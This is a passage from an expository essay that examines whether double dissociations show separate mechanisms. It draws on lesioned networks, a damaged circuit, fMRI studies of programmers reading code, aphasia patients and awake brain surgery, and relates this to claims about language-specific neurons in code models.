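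A large network with no separate parts can also produce a genuine crossover in special circumstances. Bullinaria trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular items, which followed a rule, and 20 irregular items, which did not. Both regularity and frequent practice make an item harder to lose. When the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, the two advantages roughly balanced. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. Bullinaria obtained a crossover by combining two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections. This took careful tuning, but Bullinaria notes that natural languages have a similar balance, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often. Programming languages also differ in regularity and in how often they appear in training data, so a similar crossover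 might occur in code models.

### What a dissociation excludes

In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner criticised the logic of dissociation on two grounds. A single process can produce a double dissociation, and the usual interpretation assumes that damage acts selectively, an assumption they thought most psychologists had abandoned. They proposed using reversed association instead, which rules out more kinds of single process than a crossover dissociation does.

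Dunn and Kirsner went further and took a reversed association to show that the processes behind the two tasks are independent, so that the level of one does not determine the level of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample. In a slightly simplified version, task 1 depends on two processes, p and q, and task 2 depends on p alone:

T₁ = p + q

T₂ = p

Suppose q = 1 − p², so q shrinks as p grows. Then T₁ = 1 + p − p². As p rises from 0 to 0.5, T₁ rises from 1 to 1.25 and T₂ rises from 0 to 0.5. As p rises from 0.5 to 1, T₁ falls back to 1 while T₂ keeps rising. The scores first move together and then in opposite directions, which is a reversed association, even though p determines q.

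Kadlec and van Rooij examined seven ways one or two processes could support two tasks, under increasingly strict assumptions. None of these assumptions allowed a reversed association to rule out two independent processes that each serve both tasks. The four-unit network is the same general kind of system, with four contributors instead of two.

### Machines whose design is known

Nobody can look up how a brain or a trained network works to check a conclusion drawn from damaging it. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, avoided this difficulty by damaging a simple electronic circuit, a standard memory component that stores one bit. The circuit has a "repetition" mode, in which its output copies each new input, and a "rehearsal" mode, in which it holds one value and ignores later inputs.

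Chater and Ganis worked out the effects of 30 kinds of damage to the circuit, such as a cut wire or a gate stuck at 0. Five destroyed only repetition, nine destroyed only rehearsal, and 16 destroyed both. A neuropsychologist would naturally infer that the circuit has a part for repetition, a part for rehearsal and perhaps a switch that chooses between them.

The circuit has no such parts. Its seven logic gates form two stages, and both stages take part in both tasks. One stage lets the input through or blocks it, and the other produces the output and can store it by feeding it back to itself. Chater and Ganis point out that the idea of a limited resource doesn't help here, because a gate can fail in several ways that are equally severe but have very different effects on the two tasks.

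Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a much larger test of this kind in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered several early home computers, running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time, checked which games still started, and found that some transistors were necessary for only one game.

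Engineers designed the chip before any of the three games existed, and its transistors carry out general operations such as adding numbers, so it would be a mistake to call any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". A transistor can still be necessary for just one game if the other games don't use its operation or can start without it. In the terms used for neurons, such a transistor has selective necessity without a dedicated function.

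The comparison with code models is limited because nobody designed the chip around Donkey Kong, whereas training adjusts a model's neurons directly on Go and Python code. A neuron could therefore in principle become dedicated to Go, but Jonas and Kording's result shows that the ablation alone is not enough to establish that it did.

### How far the replies reach

Defenders of double dissociation answer that it is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. Davies cites Max Coltheart, one of the founders of the field, as holding this view. In 1988, Shallice complained that researchers were treating explanations in terms of separate systems "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". On this view, a counterexample shows only that another explanation is possible, and researchers still have to judge how plausible that explanation is.

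Davies uses Bayes' theorem to make this precise. Let DD be the observed double dissociation, T₂ the theory that there are two separate pathways, and T₁ the theory that there is one:

P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The result for randomly damaged networks puts P(DD | T₁), the probability of a double dissociation given a single pathway, at about 1.3 in a million. Nobody had measured the corresponding probability for a network with two pathways, but suppose it were ten times as high and the other evidence favoured a single pathway by 20 to 1. The double dissociation would then reduce those odds to 2 to 1, so a single pathway would still be more likely, although the double dissociation would be strong evidence for two.

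The same calculation suggests comparing how often each deficit occurs. In the test by Plunkett and Bandelow, one deficit was 126 times as common as the other. They expected a network with two separate pathways to produce the two deficits at more similar rates. They also considered a double dissociation more convincing when the two patients have damage in different places. Both kinds of evidence are easy to get from a model, because researchers can repeat an ablation thousands of times and know which units they removed.

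This reply successfully defends neuropsychology, but the conclusion then depends on which alternatives researchers have considered. Davies describes how the list of alternatives grew in research on reading aloud. Some patients misread irregular words, for example by pronouncing "pint" to rhyme with "mint", and others can read real words but not invented ones. One computer model explains this with two separate routes, one for known words and one for letter-to-sound rules. A rival model also has two routes, but it uses one of them for both irregular and invented words. Both models can account for the double dissociation, so researchers now compare them on other evidence, such as patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still pronounce irregular words correctly. For a set of Go neurons, the obvious alternative is that the model also uses them for other languages, and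 a double dissociation does little to exclude it.

Another reply is that the networks in the counterexamples do have separate parts. Bullinaria argues that the disagreement over Plaut's result is only about whether to call the two damaged pathways "modules", not about how such networks behave. Malharin and colleagues conclude that a division of labour emerged in their network, because damage among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) expected damage to remain informative even about networks whose parts have blurred boundaries.

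This is convincing for the network of Plaut and Shallice, whose pathways do different jobs. It does not apply to random damage within a single pathway, where the two deficits come from different samples of the same connections. The electronic circuit is an intermediate case, since it has two distinct stages that do not correspond to the two tasks. Chater later concluded that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for discovering structure, and that each result must be judged on its merits. Even a single dissociation can be informative. For instance, patients who read familiar words well but not invented ones are hard to explain with some network models.

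The division of labour also gives little support to claims about language-specific neurons. Someone who knew only the reading scores of the damaged networks might have called the direct pathway the "abstract-word pathway" and the clean-up pathway the "concrete-word pathway". The pathways do differ, but these names would have misdescribed what each one does. Plaut and Shallice could explain the scores because they had designed the pathways and could examine how the network used them for each kind of word.

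## What functional localisers show about programmers' brains

Researchers can investigate whether programming depends on the brain's language network by scanning programmers as they read code or by studying people whose language network is damaged. Most of the evidence so far comes from scans. Like recordings of a model's neurons, scans show which parts are active during a task, but not what would happen if those parts were missing.

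### How a localiser works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which increases where brain tissue is active. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, blocks of a few cubic millimetres, and records a value for each one about every two seconds.

Researchers have often aligned many people's scans to a standard brain, averaged them and looked up where the activity was. If reading code produced activity near Broca's area, they might conclude that programmers were using language. Inferring a mental function from a location in this way, known as reverse inference, is risky because functional areas lie in slightly different places in different people. The problem is worse for the language areas because areas with other functions lie close to them, as Tuckute, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network*.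 The same point on the standard brain could belong to one person's language network and another person's multiple-demand network.

A functional localiser solves this by using a simple task to find the network in each person before researchers look at how it responds to anything else. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) used two localisers in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*. To find the language network, they compared reading sentences with reading nonsense words (nonwords), as Gao and colleagues did. Both conditions involve looking at letters and staying alert, so an area that responds more to the sentences is probably processing words and grammar. To find the multiple-demand network, they had people remember which squares had lit up in a grid. The network responds more to the hard version, which had eight squares, than to the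 easy version, which had four.

Ivanova and colleagues then chose which voxels to count. Scans of about 200 other people had shown roughly where each network lies, giving six broad regions for language and 20 for the multiple-demand network. For each participant, they took the 10% of voxels in each region with the strongest localiser effect. The voxels could differ from person to person but still came from comparable areas.

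Researchers need to measure voxels' responses in different data from those they used to choose the voxels. Suppose 1,000 voxels respond equally to sentences and nonwords, but normally distributed noise makes some appear to respond more strongly to sentences. The 100 voxels with the largest apparent difference will show an average difference of about 1.75 standard deviations of the noise, which will disappear in a second scan. Ivanova and colleagues avoided this error by choosing voxels in one run of the localiser and measuring their response to it in the other, then swapping the runs. They measured responses to code in a separate task. Researchers who use the same programs to choose neurons in a model and to test them risk the same error.

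The quality of a localiser depends on the contrast used to define it. Tuckute and colleagues note that dissociations in brain-damaged patients have historically guided the choice of contrasts. For example, a double dissociation between recognising faces and recognising objects helped motivate the localiser for face areas. The language localiser is also supported by scans of people at rest. When researchers group voxels whose activity rises and falls together in these scans, they find much the same network. This makes it less likely that the network is a product of the particular sentences and nonwords used in the localiser. Researchers have since adapted the method to language models.

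### Separating code from what the code does

To predict a program's output, a programmer has to understand the code and then carry out the operations it describes. If the operation is adding the first three numbers in a list, someone who has never programmed could do it from instructions in English. A brain area might therefore respond during the task because of the addition rather than the code.

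Earlier experiments did not separate the two. According to the review in *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use*, one compared understanding a program with spotting syntax errors, others had people look for bugs, and another studied code writing. All of these tasks involve more than understanding code.

Ivanova and colleagues wrote two versions of each problem, which described the same operations in code and in English sentences. Each participant saw only one version of any problem. In the main experiment, 24 people who knew Python read short programs and chose the correct output from four options. Half the problems involved arithmetic and half involved manipulating text. In another experiment, 19 adults read programs in ScratchJr, a language for young children in which rows of picture blocks control cartoon characters. They then watched a video and judged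 whether it matched the program. Participants got 85% of the Python problems and 79% of the ScratchJr problems right.

The table gives the estimated differences in response strength. A positive number means that the network responded more to code.

| Network and comparison | Python | ScratchJr |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand: code vs sentence problems | +1.03 | +1.38 |
| Multiple-demand: code vs reading nonwords | +2.17 | +1.23 |
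| Language: code vs sentence problems | −0.98 | −0.99 |
| Language: code vs reading nonwords | +0.78 | +0.15 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last (p = 0.29).

The multiple-demand network responded more to code than to sentences describing the same operations, so those operations cannot fully explain its response to code. The time people spent on the problems cannot explain the difference either, since they generally took longer over the sentence versions. Both versions also came with the same task. This matters because Gao and colleagues found that the network responds even to ordinary sentences when readers have a task to do, so a response to code would have meant little without the sentence comparison.

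The language network showed the opposite pattern. This resembles the crossover in a double dissociation, with brain activity in place of test scores. If both networks responded only to a problem's difficulty, they would both respond more to the same version. The result is good evidence that the networks do different things when people read code. It does not show that either network is necessary, because the experiment did not disable either one.

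The language network would probably respond less to code than to sentences even if it helped with code, so the comparison with nonwords is more informative. Python code raised the network's response above the nonword level by about 44% as much as the sentence problems did. For ScratchJr, the figure was only 13%, and the difference from nonwords could have been due to chance. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that people can understand code without engaging the language network. The ScratchJr result supports this, but Python evidently produced some response.

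The language network may have been responding to the English words in the Python programs. Programmers choose names for the values in a program, and a name like "mean" describes the value. To test whether such names mattered, Ivanova and colleagues replaced the English names in half of the Python problems with Japanese ones, written in the Latin alphabet. Eighteen of the participants knew no Japanese, so these names meant nothing to them. The change made almost no difference to the language network's response (an estimated 0.03, p = 0.84). Knowing Japanese also made almost no difference, though that comparison is weak because only six participants knew any. The estimated effect of the names is tiny compared with the 0.78 that it would need to explain. However, participants may have ignored what the names meant, since they could find the answer without it. The control also left Python's English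 keywords, such as "for" and "if", in place.

Ivanova and colleagues think it more likely that the language network was responding to the content of the problems. They found that the pattern of activity across its voxels during code problems had a correlation of 0.69 with the pattern during sentence problems and 0.65 with the pattern during ordinary sentences. The shared content of code and sentence problems could explain this difference, but the difference is small. It is also unclear why the content of Python problems would engage the language network more than the content of ScratchJr problems.

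### No area reserved for code

Many tasks besides reading code activate the multiple-demand network, so its strong response to code does not show that it is specialised for code. To look for specialised regions, Ivanova and colleagues compared the response to code in each of the network's 20 regions with the response to the hard memory task. Three regions in the left frontal lobe responded more to Python than to the memory task. However, the difference between the responses to code problems and sentence problems was about the same in these regions as in the rest of the network, which suggests that their high response came from the content of the problems. No region responded more to ScratchJr than to the hard memory task.

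They also searched the whole brain for areas that preferred code to sentences. For Python, every area they found also responded to the memory task. For ScratchJr, they found some that responded more to code than to the memory task, but these were visual areas and were probably reacting to the colourful pictures.

These results do not rule out specialised cells. A voxel contains a vast number of cells, so a few that respond only to code could go undetected among the others. Most of the participants had used the language for only a few years, and specialisation might take longer to develop. The programs were also short, and participants did not have to write or debug any.

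Ivanova and colleagues go further and argue that people's knowledge of code must be stored in the multiple-demand network, because no area outside it showed a code-specific response. Their argument assumes that an area containing that knowledge would respond more strongly to code than to sentences. Later work on patterns of activity makes that assumption doubtful.

### Logic, the left hemisphere and learning to program

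In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. The participants read five-line Python functions, then saw an input and judged whether a proposed output was correct. In the control condition, they memorised functions in which the words and symbols on each line had been shuffled. They took longer to respond in the memory task, so the extra brain activity for real code was probably not just due to difficulty.

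The same people also judged whether pairs of sentences, equations or logical statements matched, and picked out the odd digit among three while ignoring its position. Liu and colleagues compared the map of activity for code with the map for each of these tasks and found the most overlap with logic. Only about half of the participants showed more overlap between code and language than expected by chance.

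This suggests that difficulty alone does not explain the overlap between code and logic, because the digit task is difficult too. But code and logic could use different cells within the same area, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two might separate at a finer scale. Their localisers also compared language, logic and mathematics with one another, so they could miss areas that all three use.

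People whose response to language was more strongly left-sided also had a more strongly left-sided response to code. Differences in one accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the other (R² = 0.66). Liu and colleagues suggest that code may come to rely on areas in the same half of the brain as the language network because they are better connected to it. Similarly, the area that recognises written words tends to lie on the same side as a person's language network. On this account, language could influence where the brain processes code even if the language network does none of the processing.

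Ivanova and colleagues found no such left-sided preference for understanding code. The difference may come from the control conditions. Shuffled code describes no operations, so subtracting the response to it leaves the responses to both understanding the code and following what it does. In the Python experiment, the response to following what the code does was stronger on the left, which could explain the left-sided response found by Liu and colleagues. They also suggest that subtracting the sentence problems may have removed a left-sided response that code and sentences share. Neither experiment shows which explanation is correct.

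Scans of experienced programmers can't show whether learning to program created the patterns of activity in their brains. For *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms*, Liu and Bedny (2025) therefore scanned 22 students before and after their first Python course. After the course, reading Python activated a mostly left-sided network in the frontal and parietal lobes that the students also used for reasoning. The same network had responded to plain English descriptions of programs before the course. Its patterns of activity differed between "for" loops, which repeat an operation, and "if" conditionals, which carry out an operation only if a condition holds. The patterns before and after the course shared information.

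Bedny told Rosen (2025), in *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program*, that by college age "your brain already has the neural foundations for programming". The experiment supports this well. Bedny also suggested that people might be born with these foundations, but that goes beyond the evidence, because the students had spent many years at school and had used "if" in English since childhood.

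The students' reasoning network could already distinguish loops from conditionals before they knew any Python, so this ability was not originally specific to Python. Scans taken only after the course, and only while the students read Python, could not have shown this.

### Information in a network that responds weakly

An area's average response can hide information in its pattern. Suppose an area has just two voxels:

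| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a "for" loop | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading an "if" conditional | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average is the same for both kinds of program, but anyone who knows both values can tell which kind the person was reading. Researchers do this with hundreds of voxels by training a simple classifier on some scans and testing it on the rest. If it does better than chance, they say they can decode the property from that area.

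Srikant, Lipkin and colleagues (2022) applied this method to the scans of the 24 Python readers in *Convergent Representations of Computer Programs in Human and Artificial Neural Networks*. They could decode from either network whether a program contained a loop, a conditional or neither, and whether it worked with text or numbers, but not whether its names were English or Japanese. The multiple-demand network was better for predicting how many steps a program would take to run, which a reader often can't work out without following the program.

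Neuroscientists call a property "encoded" if they can infer it from someone's brain signals, according to an article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The rest of the brain may not use that information. In the same experiment, Srikant and colleagues could tell code from sentences using activity in the auditory areas, although the participants were reading in silence. Perhaps people hear sentences in their heads more than they hear code. The result doesn't show that they need their auditory areas to understand Python.

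Loops and conditionals look different on the page, so differences in brain activity between them could also reflect how the code looks. Srikant and colleagues could decode many properties of programs about as well from visual areas as from the other two networks. They therefore tested whether adding a network's activity improved on predictions from the visual areas alone. Adding the language network's activity improved predictions of loops and conditionals and of program length, but not of data types or running time.

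Even this information may have concerned little more than which words and symbols a program contained. Srikant and colleagues also used brain activity to predict how various code models represent each program. For comparison, they built a crude representation that ignores token order by giving each token a random list of numbers and adding the lists together. Activity in the language network predicted the real models' representations no better than it predicted this one.

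*Contribution of the language network to the comprehension of Python programming code* addresses the question of words more directly by reanalysing the scans of Liu and colleagues' 15 programmers. Each function contained either a loop or a conditional, and all had five lines with the same indentation. A classifier using activity in the temporal-lobe part of the language network distinguished loops from conditionals with 66.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 46.7% for shuffled functions, which kept the words but lost the structure.

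The classifier might have had an advantage on the real functions because there were four times as many of them as shuffled ones. But accuracy was still 65.8% when the experimenters used only a quarter of the real functions, so the mere presence of a word such as "for" probably does not explain the result. A more serious problem is that participants read the real functions for their meaning but only memorised the shuffled ones. This difference in task, rather than the loss of structure, could have made the shuffled functions harder to decode.

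Signal strength in the same language areas rose by only about 0.1% on average for real functions, compared with 0.65% in the reasoning areas, yet the classifier was about equally accurate in both. The response in the language areas also peaked earlier, at about 9 seconds for loops and 12 seconds for conditionals, compared with 15 and 16 seconds in the reasoning areas. The experimenters propose that the language network forms a first, surface-level representation of a program, which the reasoning areas then use to work out what the program does.

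The timing fits this proposal but is not strong evidence for it. Blood flow changes slowly, and the delay can differ between brain areas for reasons unrelated to the order of processing. An early response could also be a by-product of reading that the reasoning areas never use.

The experimenters distinguish two ways the language network might contribute. It might describe the program in ordinary language, much like the comments programmers write beside their code, or it might have adapted its processing of grammar to the structure of code. They favour the first possibility, partly because people usually learn to program long after they learn to speak. If they are right, the network would be processing ordinary language, as it normally does, and a programmer might not need the description.

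A later conference abstract, *Language as “assistive technology” for programming* (Liu and Bedny, 2025), gives this idea some support. It reports scans of 30 students who had taken a Python course. Liu and Bedny could again tell loops from conditionals by activity in the language areas, both when the students read code and when they read plain English versions. In two areas, a classifier trained on code also worked on English, and vice versa, as one would expect if both produced a similar description. But one of the two was the angular gyrus, which Tuckute and colleagues now exclude from the language network because it behaves differently from the rest.

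According to *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, confusing code produces a distinctive electrical signal in the brain about 400 to 700 milliseconds after a programmer first looks at it. The signal resembles the one that follows an unexpected but plausible word in a sentence. People may therefore revise their understanding of a program much as they revise their understanding of a text, but the resemblance does not show that the language network does the revising.

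### Why scans cannot show what programmers need

Researchers can ask three separate questions about a brain area: how strongly it responds to code, whether they can decode anything about the code from its activity, and whether people need it to understand code. The language network responds weakly to Python, but its activity contains information about the program. Neither finding shows whether people need the network to understand code.

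An area that responds weakly during a task may still be essential to it, because it might do a small but necessary part of the work, or do it briefly. An area can also be necessary for a task without responding more strongly to it than to other tasks. Ivanova and colleagues point out that damage to parts of the left parietal lobe can impair people's ability to work with numbers, even though those parts show no selective response to numbers in scans. They suggest that part of the multiple-demand network could likewise be essential for code without being selective for it.

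A strong response also does not prove that a brain area, or a neuron in a model, is necessary for a task. The multiple-demand network might respond because people are checking their answers or trying harder, while other areas are sufficient to solve the problem.

To find out, researchers have to interfere with the language network or study people who have lost it. The researchers who reanalysed the 15 programmers' scans suggest disrupting the network with magnetic pulses, or keeping it busy by having people repeat speech while they read code. They also suggest testing programmers with aphasia.

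## What brain damage shows about language, reasoning and programming

A full double dissociation between language and programming would need two patients who were both programmers before their injuries. One would have severe aphasia but still understand code. The other would speak and read English normally but no longer be able to follow a program. Their scores would also have to cross over, with the first patient scoring higher than the second on code and lower on language.

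Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of either kind of patient. Severe aphasia is rare, and researchers would need a patient who also used to program. The available evidence comes mostly from people with severe aphasia who solved puzzles or did arithmetic, and from people with damage to the multiple-demand network. A recent report also describes an engineer who read code during brain surgery.

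### Two men who lost grammar but could still reason

Kean and colleagues tested the two most relevant patients, men identified as S.A. and G.S. Both had large injuries to the left frontal and temporal lobes, where the language network lies. S.A. was 45 when an infection inside his skull damaged his brain, and 78 when he was tested. G.S. had a stroke at 48 and took the tests at 50.

Both men scored at or near chance on tests of grammar, whether they heard the sentences or read them. They had great difficulty with sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Knowing the words is not enough to understand this sentence, because a dolphin could just as well splash a diver.

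In the main reasoning task, the men saw a short list of numbers and the list that a hidden rule turned it into. For example, [5, 7] became [7, 5, 7]. They then saw a new list, wrote down what they thought it would become and learned whether they were right. Each rule came with up to 14 problems, and the experimenters moved on once someone had answered four in a row correctly. Because the men had to write their own answers, they were very unlikely to get four in a row by guessing.

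S.A. solved 19 of 25 rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Forty people of similar age without brain damage each tried ten of the rules, and neither man differed significantly from this group on the Crawford–Howell test (p > 0.499). According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the men could also explain the rules by gesturing or sketching, as when G.S. drew a diagram for "reverse the numbers".

The men also took a standard matrix test, in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern of shapes. S.A. got 25 of 30 right and G.S. got 26. S.A. scored 2.3 standard deviations above the average for his age, higher than about 99% of people, and G.S. scored 1.8 above the average for his, higher than about 96%.

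The matrix scores are stronger evidence than the list scores. On the lists, a nonsignificant difference from the control group could hide a moderate loss, especially for S.A., who missed six of his 25 rules. But a man who scores far above average on the matrices after losing most of his grammar can't have lost much of the ability they require, unless he was extraordinary before the damage.

Kean and colleagues also scanned healthy adults during similar tasks. The language network responded more when people were looking for a rule than when they were applying one they already knew. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02) but small, at 0.26 compared with 1.55 between sentences and nonwords. The scans alone could not show whether people need this extra activity to find rules. That is unlikely, because the patients could find the rules despite extensive damage to the network.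 Kean and colleagues chose people with profound aphasia because someone with a milder impairment might be reasoning with what is left of the language network.

### Why finding a rule is not reading code

A programmer could write each of the 40 rules as a short program. In Python, for example, "move the first three numbers to the end" is `l[3:] + l[:3]`. So S.A. and G.S. were working out what a short program does, without seeing any code.

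In the list task, S.A. and G.S. worked out the rule from inputs and outputs, whereas someone reading code starts with a written rule and works out what it does to an input. The task also contained no code notation. To understand `l[3:] + l[:3]`, a reader has to know that the square brackets select part of a list and that the plus sign joins two lists instead of adding numbers. Longer programs also contain names that refer back to earlier lines, and blocks nested inside other blocks. If the language network helps with code, it may well do so by analysing this notation.

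Keeping one kind of reasoning does not guarantee keeping another. In the healthy adults, looking for rules and solving matrix puzzles engaged the multiple-demand network, but judging arguments of the form "if the block is large, then it is blue" did not engage it more when the logic became harder. Following an "if" statement in a program seems at least as similar to judging these arguments as to finding a rule. Kean and colleagues could not test S.A. and G.S. on the arguments because the arguments were written in sentences.

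Arithmetic is closer to code in that it has a written notation. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men with large injuries to the left half of the brain and severe problems with grammar. All three could still add, subtract, multiply, divide and solve problems with brackets. Brackets change the value of an expression by changing its structure. For example, 12 − (5 − 2) is 9, but (12 − 5) − 2 is 5. The men could handle this kind of structure even though they could not reliably use the structure of a sentence.

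Code has nested structure too, but it also has keywords, most of which are English words, and names the programmer made up. The three men had some difficulty with number words, such as "seven", though they could calculate with digits. A programmer with similar injuries might cope with the brackets in a program but still have trouble with "while" and "return".

Researchers could address this by pairing each program with examples of what it does, like those in the list task. If a programmer with aphasia could follow the examples but not the program, the problem would be with the notation. Even that result would not show that the language network normally analyses code, because the person might no longer recognise the keywords. It would be much easier to interpret a case in which a programmer with severe aphasia could still read code.

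### A professor who programmed after a stroke

Mark Brodie, a computer science professor at Simpson College in Iowa, had a stroke in November 2019 that left him unable to speak, spell or type. By February 2021, a speech therapist was using an app that Brodie had written with his wife, Carolyn, who also teaches computer science. The app simulates online banking so that people with brain injuries can practise paying bills and transferring money.

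Brodie does not clearly supply the missing case of a programmer with aphasia. Daniel (2022), in *Computer science professor used his stroke to create an app*, reports that he could understand what other people said. Part of his difficulty was apraxia of speech, a problem with controlling the movements that produce words. He also told Simpson College, for its article *Coding for a Cause*, that the stroke had affected his programming and mathematics. He had recovered much of his speech by the time he finished therapy in May 2020, and the couple began work on the app only after that.

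No one has published tests of how well Brodie could read code while his aphasia was at its worst. At most, his story shows an association, in which language and programming suffered together and later improved. The stroke could have caused this by damaging separate systems, so the association does not show that Brodie needed language to program.

### Patients who reason less well

Many people with aphasia have trouble with reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 people who had aphasia after a left-hemisphere stroke with 23 who had normal language after one. One task was to put the pictures of a story in order. The people with aphasia averaged 35% and the others 61%. The difference was significant after adjusting for age, education, time since the stroke and the size of the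 injury.

Scores on this task were also related to how well people understood speech, but not significantly to how fluently they spoke or how well they named objects. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps because people talk to themselves silently while working on a problem. They reject the idea that the patients misunderstood the task, since patients could show on the easy early items that they knew what to do.

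However, the correlation with understanding speech was weak (r = 0.27), accounting for only about 7% of the variation in scores. The evidence that reasoning was especially affected is also doubtful. In a task that requires less reasoning, spotting what is missing from a picture, the people with aphasia averaged 49% and the others 69%. This difference was not significant after the same adjustments, but a gap of about 20 points is not obviously smaller than one of 26, and finding significance in one task but not the other does not show that the gaps differ. By the standards for their age, seven of the 37 people with aphasia were impaired at spotting what was missing and only five at ordering the pictures.

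An earlier experiment by the same group, which Baldo and colleagues summarise, is more persuasive because it found a significant interaction. Some of its matrix puzzles could be solved by completing a visual pattern, while others required reasoning about how shapes were related. People with aphasia did disproportionately badly on the puzzles about relations. But if those puzzles were simply harder, losing some general resource could produce the same result.

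Kean and colleagues attribute these findings to strokes that damage the language areas and neighbouring reasoning areas together. In the 2015 study, the average injury was 136 cubic centimetres in people with aphasia and 32 in the others. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but injuries of the same size can be in different places. Finding that aphasia goes with poor reasoning but not with poor vision would not show that language damage impairs reasoning, because damage to a neighbouring reasoning area would produce the same pattern.

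If people needed language to find rules or solve matrix puzzles, S.A. and G.S. should have failed. Their success is therefore better evidence about whether language is necessary than a correlation across many patients would be. Language may still help most people to reason, and two patients cannot show how often reasoning survives severe aphasia. Kean and colleagues accept that putting part of a problem into words can help people keep track of it, as writing down digits or drawing a diagram can.

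### What a normal score leaves open

A patient may get a normal score by doing the task in an unusual way. S.A. had 33 years after his injury to develop other methods, such as picturing the lists. G.S. had only two years, which makes a slow reorganisation of the brain less likely, but he might still have changed his strategy within that time. The scans of healthy adults help here, because those people had no injury to compensate for and their language network still responded very little to the reasoning tasks.

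For Python, scans are weaker evidence that healthy programmers read it without the language network, because the network does respond to it somewhat. If a programmer with severe aphasia could still read Python, that would show that people can read it without this response. Healthy programmers might still use the network, perhaps because it makes reading code faster or easier.

Both men also grew up with normal language and were in their forties when they lost it. They may have needed language to acquire abilities that they could later use without it. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman known as Chelsea, who was born with a hearing loss that nobody treated until she was 32. She then got hearing aids and encountered spoken and signed language for the first time, but she never learned much of either. She did well on several visual and spatial tests but much worse on matrix puzzles and on putting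 pictures in order.

This might mean that reasoning develops better with language. But someone who grows up without language probably also misses much of what other children learn at school and from conversation, and we can't separate these causes with a single case. Language could easily matter more for learning to program than for learning to reason, because programmers learn largely from explanations, manuals and other people's comments. Someone might need English to learn Python and still be able to read it after losing English.

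### Losing code while keeping language

The most likely cause of a selective loss of programming would be damage to the multiple-demand network. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018) studied 80 people with brain injuries. They used maps based on scans of healthy people to estimate how much of each injury lay in the multiple-demand network and how much lay in the language network. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but damage to the language network did not. The opposite was true of verbal fluency, measured by how many words people can produce in a limited time.

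This is good evidence that the two networks support different abilities, although the maps gave only estimates of where each patient's networks had been. The study did not test programming. Damage to the multiple-demand network would probably impair it, since understanding code involves solving problems and strongly activates the network. But a programmer with such damage would also have trouble with many other demanding tasks. The case would show that programming is separable from language, but not that any part of the brain is reserved for programming.

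Surgeons have come closer to the missing case by briefly disrupting a programmer's brain. Europa Press' *Un estudio logra preservar la habilidad en programación de un ingeniero operado* (2026) describes an operation at Bellvitge University Hospital, near Barcelona, on a 41-year-old software engineer with a slow-growing tumour close to the language areas. He stayed awake and judged whether proposed results for pieces of code were correct while the surgeons electrically stimulated different places on the surface of his brain.

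The team found two places in the left frontal lobe that were important for understanding code. Object naming, the usual language test during such operations, had not detected either. The surgeons left both places intact and removed the whole tumour. Three months later, the engineer performed as well as before and could return to work.

This looks like a temporary single dissociation, with code impaired and language spared. But naming objects requires only single words, so the test could miss an area that people need for grammar. The surgeons also found important fibres at the end of the arcuate fasciculus, a nerve bundle essential for language, so the two places might belong to the language network. Judging code is also harder than naming an object, so a mild disturbance might affect only the code task.

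Chance could also produce false positives. The engineer answered 104 of 126 problems correctly while the surgeons were mapping the surface of his brain, so he got about 17% wrong. Even if the current caused none of these errors, he would still get two out of two problems wrong at a given place about 3% of the time. If the surgeons tested 20 places this way, they would have an almost even chance of finding at least one false positive. More repetitions at each place would make false positives much less likely.

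In 2023, surgeons at the same hospital used a similar method to protect a patient's ability to play chess. According to Scientific American's *Surgeons Identify—And Save—A Patient's Chess-Playing Brain Area*, stimulating one area repeatedly left him unable to tell whether a chess move was legal. The French neurosurgeon Emmanuel Mandonnet, who reviewed the paper on the operation, doubted that surgeons need a special test for every skill. He suggested that standard tasks, such as repeating six numbers backwards, might be enough to find most of the areas that matter, though perhaps not those for remembering complicated rules.

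The two places in the engineer's frontal lobe could likewise be necessary for keeping several things in mind, which people have to do when they read code but not when they name an object. If so, they are not dedicated to programming, just as the transistors in the microprocessor experiment were not dedicated to Donkey Kong.

Researchers can also use magnetic pulses to disrupt brain activity in healthy programmers. Ahmad, Endres and colleagues did this in *Causal Relationships and Programming Outcomes* (2024), which they believe was the first experiment of its kind on programming. The brain region they stimulated explained 2.2% of the variation in how long people took to finish a task. This suggests that stimulation can slightly affect programming speed, but it does not show that anyone needs a particular region to understand code.

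A simpler method is to keep the language network busy while people read code. Kean and colleagues argue that researchers must also test an equally difficult nonverbal task and show that the verbal task interferes more. Repeating syllables would not be a suitable verbal task, because it mainly occupies the areas that process and produce speech sounds, not the language network.

### How much of the double dissociation exists

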